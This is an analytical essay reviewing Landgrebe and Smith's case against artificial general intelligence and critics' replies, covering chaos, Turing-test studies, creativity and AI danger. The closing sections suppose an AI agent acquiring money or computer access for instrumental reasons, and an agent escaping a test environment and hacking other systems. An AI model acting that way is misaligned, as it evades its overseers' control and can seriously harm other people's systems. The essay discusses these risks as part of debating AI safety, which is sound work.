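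Landgrebe and Smith also state in their reply that premises 1 and 3 are both false "for all the reasons presented in our book". This is puzzling because premise 1 is a weaker version of their own step 4, so if it is false, their main argument fails. They may have meant premise 2, since Simon's dilemma concerns premises 2 and 3. Rejecting premise 3 is also risky for them, because if a brain that was a computer could cope without adequate and synoptic models, it is hard to see why an artificial computer couldn't.

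### Copying a mind and making a new one

Simon calls the second argument the Emulation Argument. It shares its first premise with the Coping Argument:

1. There are complex systems that nobody can model adequately and synoptically on a computer.
2. Human brains are among these systems.
3. If nobody can model brains in this way, nobody can emulate them in software faithfully enough for "whole brain emulation", which means reproducing a brain's workings on a computer.
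4. If nobody can emulate brains that faithfully, they are not computers.
5. So human brains are not computers.

Simon grants the first two premises for the sake of argument, although he thinks it debatable how chaotic a healthy brain is. His objection uses the distinction between a type (a kind of thing) and a token (one particular instance). Forecasters can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do, even though they can't say days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit.

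A faithful emulation could mean a copy of a particular person's brain, which would have to make every choice that person would make. Simon accepts that this may be impossible, because a tiny error could tip a close decision. But on this reading premise 4 is false, since a machine could have human-level intelligence without copying anybody. A faithful emulation could also mean a new example of human-level intelligence. On that reading premise 3 is false, or at least unsupported, because making a new example needn't involve predicting what any existing person will do. Landgrebe and Smith themselves joke that people can create intelligence by having children, and no parent has a model that predicts the child. Parents don't engineer their children, so this illustrates the distinction but doesn't show that engineers could create intelligence without such a model.

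Simon compares an artificial intelligence that always behaved a little differently from the human kind to the SP-1200, a drum machine that hip-hop producers used in the 1980s. The machine forces beats onto a coarse grid, so it can't reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing, but people still make music with it. A critic who denied that it was music would have to show that the missing variations are what make drumming music. Likewise, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that whatever a computer model of the brain leaves out is essential to intelligence.

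Landgrebe and Smith's 2024 reply does not answer this objection, and a remark in their 2026 paper seems to help Simon. They say that nobody could specify the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in a brain, and that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only "one trajectory of a non-ergodic system" and would not predict an open environment. But a living person's brain also follows only one trajectory, and it doesn't contain a predictive model of everything around it either. If an exact simulation received the same kinds of input as a living brain, it should respond about as well. The difficulty of measuring 10²⁶ particles is a serious obstacle to copying a particular person, but a new mind would not have to start in any particular person's state.

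A small example, which comes from neither side of the debate, shows how a system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable in kind. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one part in two thousand:

| Step | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.2001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 | 0.0039 |
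| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1013 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.7431 |

The gap sometimes shrinks, but on average it roughly doubles at each step. Since 0.0001 × 2¹³ is about 0.8, anyone who knows the starting value only to within 0.0001 can say almost nothing about where the run will be after 13 steps.

The long-run pattern, however, has an exact formula. For almost every starting value, the share of results below a number *c* approaches (2/π) arcsin(√*c*), which is exactly one third when *c* = 0.25. Exceptions include 0.75, which never changes. To produce a typical run, a programmer can pick almost any starting value and doesn't need to match anyone else's.

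The system in this example is ergodic and its rule never changes, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's hardest cases are non-ergodic, and in some of them the rules and the range of possible states change too. If the 4 in the formula drifted unpredictably, the figure of one third could become unreliable. Their warning that a simple betting game does not generalise to real complex systems applies here too. The example shows that chaos alone does not prevent anyone from producing a new instance of a type, but not that human-level intelligence is a type that engineers can produce.

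### Hurricanes and driverless cars

Hurricanes are a harder test because they have several of the features that the book treats as signs of complexity. Forecasts of their paths have nevertheless become much more accurate over the past few decades, and the US National Hurricane Center now consults AI models alongside older models based on atmospheric physics. Forecasters still can't predict days ahead exactly where a storm will come ashore.

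An inexact model of a complex system can be very useful, and it can improve a good deal without becoming exact. A storm forecast that gives a city an extra day to evacuate is valuable even if it can't predict which streets will flood. But such forecasts don't refute Landgrebe and Smith, who use weather forecasting as their example of a partial emulation in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) and say that machines can manage no more than this for the human mind. Forecasting a storm's path and strength is also a narrow task, and success at it is little evidence that a machine could deal with the whole range of human problems.

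Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger claim about driverless cars. In a passage on page 179, which Rapaport quotes, they say that "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof" is necessary, and that nobody can attain it where complex systems are involved. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have that sort of reliability either. He proposes comparing the total number of serious accidents, and adds that driverless cars might have fewer of the accidents people have, but also some new kinds.

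Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency vehicles, sometimes by stopping in the road where most human drivers would have moved aside.

Waymo's comparisons suggest that cars can become safer than human drivers without a mathematical proof of reliability, which counts against the demand on page 179. But they don't show that a car can handle every situation a person can. When the police close a road, for example, a driver may have to understand why and what the police want everyone to do. Such situations are rare enough that a car can handle them badly and still have an excellent injury record, but an AGI would have to handle them about as well as people do.

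## Language models, new problems and danger without a will

Landgrebe and Smith say that general AI must be able to deal with new situations and that ChatGPT can't. In their 2024 reply to critics, they ask whether anything has changed since their book came out, perhaps because of ChatGPT, and answer "Certainly not."

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to continue a sequence of words. The model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Landgrebe and Smith say that nothing more is going on. They think the model understands neither the question nor its own answer, because it knows nothing. They compare the things it describes to those in a work of fiction, which have only the qualities that the author's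 sentences give them. They also say that it cannot take part in a conversation and can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material, though they admit that this material covers a very wide range.

Their account of the mechanism is broadly right, although companies also train these models further by rewarding good answers. But it leaves out how much a model has to compute to find a likely continuation. After "347 × 29 =", the right continuation is 10,063, and a model that has never seen this product can't reliably find it without doing something equivalent to multiplication. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a pocket calculator does this too and knows nothing. They may be right if knowledge requires consciousness, which they say machines lack, but the coping clause in their definition of AGI doesn't include consciousness.

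### Judging a machine by its output

Robert West, a psychologist at University College London, thinks general intelligence can be judged by output. In *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) Is Conceivable*, West (2024) finds the book's arguments cogent but doubts they are mathematical proofs. He also says they concern only one version of AGI, a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system. In another version, a system is generally intelligent if its output across a wide range of tasks meets the criteria people use to call one another intelligent. West thinks computers already beat people by the narrow standard of intelligence tests. He expected them to acquire broader abilities, such as planning for a new challenge, within a few years, and thought acquiring a lasting purpose would be the biggest leap.

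Landgrebe and Smith call it a serious mistake to attribute intelligence to a computer because of its output, since computers "just compute what they were parametrised to compute". But their own coping clause is a test of output, so they can argue that today's machines' output isn't good enough, but not that output is irrelevant. They have a stronger case when they say that quantum computers, which West mentions as a reason to expect progress, would do little for AI.

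### Too many conversations to train on

Landgrebe and Smith also tell West that nobody could obtain the material to train a model for conversation. They reason that each remark depends on the earlier ones, so after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, and after a few more, than stars in the universe.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of twenty words. Most are gibberish, but just ten sensible choices for each word would still give 10²⁰ sequences.

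However, the same reasoning would show that no program can play Go well. A Go board has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and AlphaGo's designers trained it on only about 30 million positions from human games before having it play against itself. Its training covered almost none of the possible positions, yet Landgrebe and Smith grant that it plays better than people. It could do this because it learned patterns that many positions share and applied them to new ones. Language models generalise too, which is why they can answer a question that nobody has asked in those words before.

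The best answer open to Landgrebe and Smith is that conversation, unlike Go, has no fixed rules. A Go program can play itself millions of times and learn from who wins. In a conversation, people change the subject, invent words and want different things, and often nobody can say who won. The Astral Codex Ten review quotes a passage in which Landgrebe and Smith say that new behaviour can emerge at every stage, so the examples come from "a constantly changing, evasive distribution". This argument is better than the one about stars because no amount of training material would remove the difficulty it describes.

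A result from Go even gives it some support. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program with a strategy that a human opponent would easily have spotted. The program was far better than people at ordinary games, but its training had not prepared it for this strategy.

### Passing as a person

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both trying to appear human, and then has to say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The interrogators messaged the person and the machine at the same time for up to five minutes. The results cover 1,023 rounds of the test.

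The table gives each system's win rate, the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50 per cent. The "persona" prompt told the model to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
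|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human far more often than they picked the real person. This is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that chatbots cannot take part in conversations. The prompts also gave the models news from after their training ended, so they had material to discuss beyond their training data.

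But a typical game had only eight messages, and most interrogators made small talk. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence. Interrogators did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, which is roughly what Landgrebe and Smith would predict. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith set a much higher standard for mastering language. The machine must manage conversations of any length without requiring the special effort that people now make when talking to machines.

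Results vary with the form of the test. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall, but in only 60 per cent of games against a model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, which has much less training text than English.

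Speech has been harder. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system's English responses to be human 38 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for human speakers. One of the book's examples, which Ragnar Fjelland (2024) recounts in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, may be relevant. Landgrebe and Smith say that the right length for a pause depends on the whole situation, including whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party. In the written test, Jones and Bergen could delay each message using a short formula based on its length. Speech probably requires better timing. But several of the spoken systems, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and their scores don't show a permanent limit.

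### Chatbots as therapists

Jana Sedlakova, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, takes a middle position on chatbots in psychotherapy. She draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who sees making a claim as a social act. Speakers commit themselves to giving reasons for what they say, and others may hold them to it. A therapy chatbot can write "I am proud of you", but it makes no such commitment. To that extent, she agrees with Landgrebe and Smith.

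Sedlakova doesn't think this settles the matter. People tend to treat humanlike software as human whatever its real abilities, and she thinks mathematical arguments won't stop them. The book's standard for conversation also depends partly on whether people feel constrained by the machine, and she points out that they may get used to it. A chatbot could then become part of ordinary conversation without gaining any human ability. This is risky for patients, who may trust the chatbot's advice too much. The US National Eating Disorders Association had to take its chatbot, Tessa, offline because it gave users harmful responses.

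Landgrebe and Smith reply that an intelligent person who uses such a chatbot will know it is a machine, and can only "trick herself into having apparent conversations" with it. The Turing test results show that people don't always know. Even when they do, the knowledge may not protect them, since many people grew attached to ELIZA. Sedlakova's objection therefore stands, but it concerns how people behave and gives no reason to expect AGI. She has since proposed, in the University of Zurich's *AI in psychotherapy* (2025), that people think of such an AI as a fictional character and not as a digital therapist. This is close to Landgrebe and Smith's own comparison with fiction.

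### Creativity

Maria Hedblom's essay discusses creativity, which she says the book neglected. On the standard definition, a creative product is new and valuable. Hedblom asked the image generator Midjourney for pictures of dogs, and it combined dogs with the styles of famous painters well enough for her to credit it with a modest, everyday kind of creativity. Jason Allen had also won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture he made using Midjourney.

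Other requests went less well. The dogs "in the style of Frida Kahlo" varied little and wore flower crowns, which are more typical of pictures of Kahlo than of her painting style. A request for "a dog without dogness" produced ordinary dogs. Hedblom concludes that Midjourney can make creative products but isn't a creative agent, because it has no motives and is never satisfied with a picture. Allen had to keep revising his prompts and decide when to stop.

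Landgrebe and Smith answer with the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They admire it greatly but call it non-creative, because it does worse on proteins from families with no known structures. They add that people are responsible for the output of machine learning, just as people were responsible for building Cologne Cathedral.

The point about unfamiliar proteins is a factual claim that better programs could prove wrong. But no achievement by a machine could count against the cathedral comparison, because people will have built the machine, or built whatever built it. The comparison also gives the builders too much credit. AlphaGo's engineers designed its training, but they could not have beaten a Go champion themselves.

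### New proteins and new theorems

Landgrebe and Smith say that AlphaGo "cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not encountered before", and that ChatGPT is confined to its training material. Protein design and mathematics are two fields where these claims can be tested.

AI models can design proteins that do not occur in nature, and some of these bind to their intended targets in laboratory tests. The models therefore do more than repeat known proteins. This doesn't refute the remark about AlphaFold, since a new protein can fold in a familiar way.

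If AI agents prove a theorem for which nobody has published a proof, they can't have copied the proof from their training material. One example would be a proof that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that such a problem still pertains to the training material, which includes the equations and many of the relevant techniques. But in that sense, human mathematicians also work only on problems that pertain to what they have studied.

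Landgrebe and Smith could also say that AI agents find proofs by trial and error, which Scheler's definition of intelligence excludes. But mathematicians also try out and discard ideas, sometimes for decades. Landgrebe and Smith could further reply that a theorem of this kind would not make turbulence easier to predict. This is true, and a proof that the equations produce infinite speeds might even help their case a little, because real fluids never reach such speeds and the equations would have to stop describing them accurately before that point.

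Landgrebe and Smith's strongest reply is again that these problems have fixed rules. Agents can check a proof by computer and try again if it fails, and a laboratory can test whether a protein binds. A machine looking after young children in a playground, which they say nobody can engineer, would have no such check. So the new proteins count against the claim that AI cannot solve new problems, as would a new theorem, but neither would show that AI could cope with the whole of human life.

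### The second edition

In the 2025 edition, Landgrebe and Smith added a discussion of practical intelligence, based on the distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. They also argue that we are not living in a computer simulation, and that "AI ethics" should be called the ethics of human uses of AI. None of the 14 chapters on the contents page is devoted to answering critics.

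The distinction between knowing how and knowing that applies to the playground because looking after children is largely know-how. It also brings the book closer to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers could not acquire humanlike intelligence without a body, a childhood and a culture. Fjelland thinks Landgrebe and Smith show that Dreyfus was basically right. But he also reports that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig joked that a better title would have mentioned only rule-based systems "without learning". Later systems did learn, and they overcame many of the limits Dreyfus had described. New systems could also overcome the limits described in an argument from know-how, because such an argument depends on what machines can learn to do and not on a theorem.

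### Danger without general intelligence

Fjelland accepts that AGI is impossible but rejects the book's title. He worries that people will lose skills they no longer practise and trust machines too much, not that robots will revolt. In 1995 the GPS antenna on the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* stopped working properly about an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The crew relied on the false positions for some thirty hours, even after an officer failed to see an expected buoy, and the ship ran aground. Fjelland also fears that technology leaders who consider progress inevitable will make it inevitable. He suggests that Landgrebe and Smith could fix the book by changing the title and removing both the subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and the last page.

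Landgrebe and Smith agree that people lose skills, such as map reading, but say that their book is about whether anyone can create intelligence, not about the social effects of technology. That is a fair defence of the book's argument, but it doesn't justify the subtitle's assurance that readers need not be afraid. They also say that most people simply exchange one repetitive habit for another, "from the rosary to the iPhone". This doesn't answer the example of the *Royal Majesty*, whose crew needed the skill they had stopped using.

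West is more concerned about who controls the technology. He imagines networks of semi-autonomous systems that prompt themselves and pursue a lasting goal "by whatever means" they calculate to be best. A rich oligarchy could use them to gain more wealth and power, while democratic institutions could use them to help people weigh evidence. Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss this part of his essay.

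In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon adds that a machine could be dangerous without mastering complex systems. It would only have to outperform people at a wide range of tasks that help it gain power. People haven't mastered such systems either, but they have far more power than chimpanzees. Landgrebe and Smith reply that seeking power requires a will, which chimpanzees have but computers can never have.

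Landgrebe and Smith may be right that machines have no will, but the danger depends on what a machine does. A chess program has no desire to win, yet it takes its opponent's pieces and closes off their escape routes because it calculates that those moves lead to a win. An AI agent with a goal outside a game might likewise acquire money or access to computers, because these are useful for almost any goal. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the world is much harder to deal with than a chessboard, but that reply relies on their main argument about complex systems, to which the lack of a will adds nothing.

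They also tell Schulz and Hastings that a machine's "intended behaviour does not always occur". Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked other systems. Landgrebe and Smith could class this as a malfunction, and it wouldn't show that machines could take over the world. But the agent could still do serious harm, whether or not it wanted anything.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer draws a more worrying conclusion from the book. He suggests that complexity may rule out AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) but not AI itself, since people often build things they don't understand. He thinks that Landgrebe and Smith rest very strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions", and notes that language models had already mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning. But he takes their argument about complexity seriously. Nobody can yet model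 the behaviour of a roundworm with only 302 neurons, even though scientists have mapped all the connections between them.

This reading keeps the claim that nobody can adequately model a complex system, but drops the claim that engineers need such a model before they can build the system. Landgrebe and Smith would object that every computer program is a logic system, but in practice engineers often can't predict what a large AI system will do. The reviewer goes too far in saying that intelligent systems will "forever defy" formal guarantees of safety, because he gives no proof that covers future methods, just as Landgrebe and Smith give none in their case against AGI. But if he is even partly right, the limits on modelling are a reason to fear AI more.
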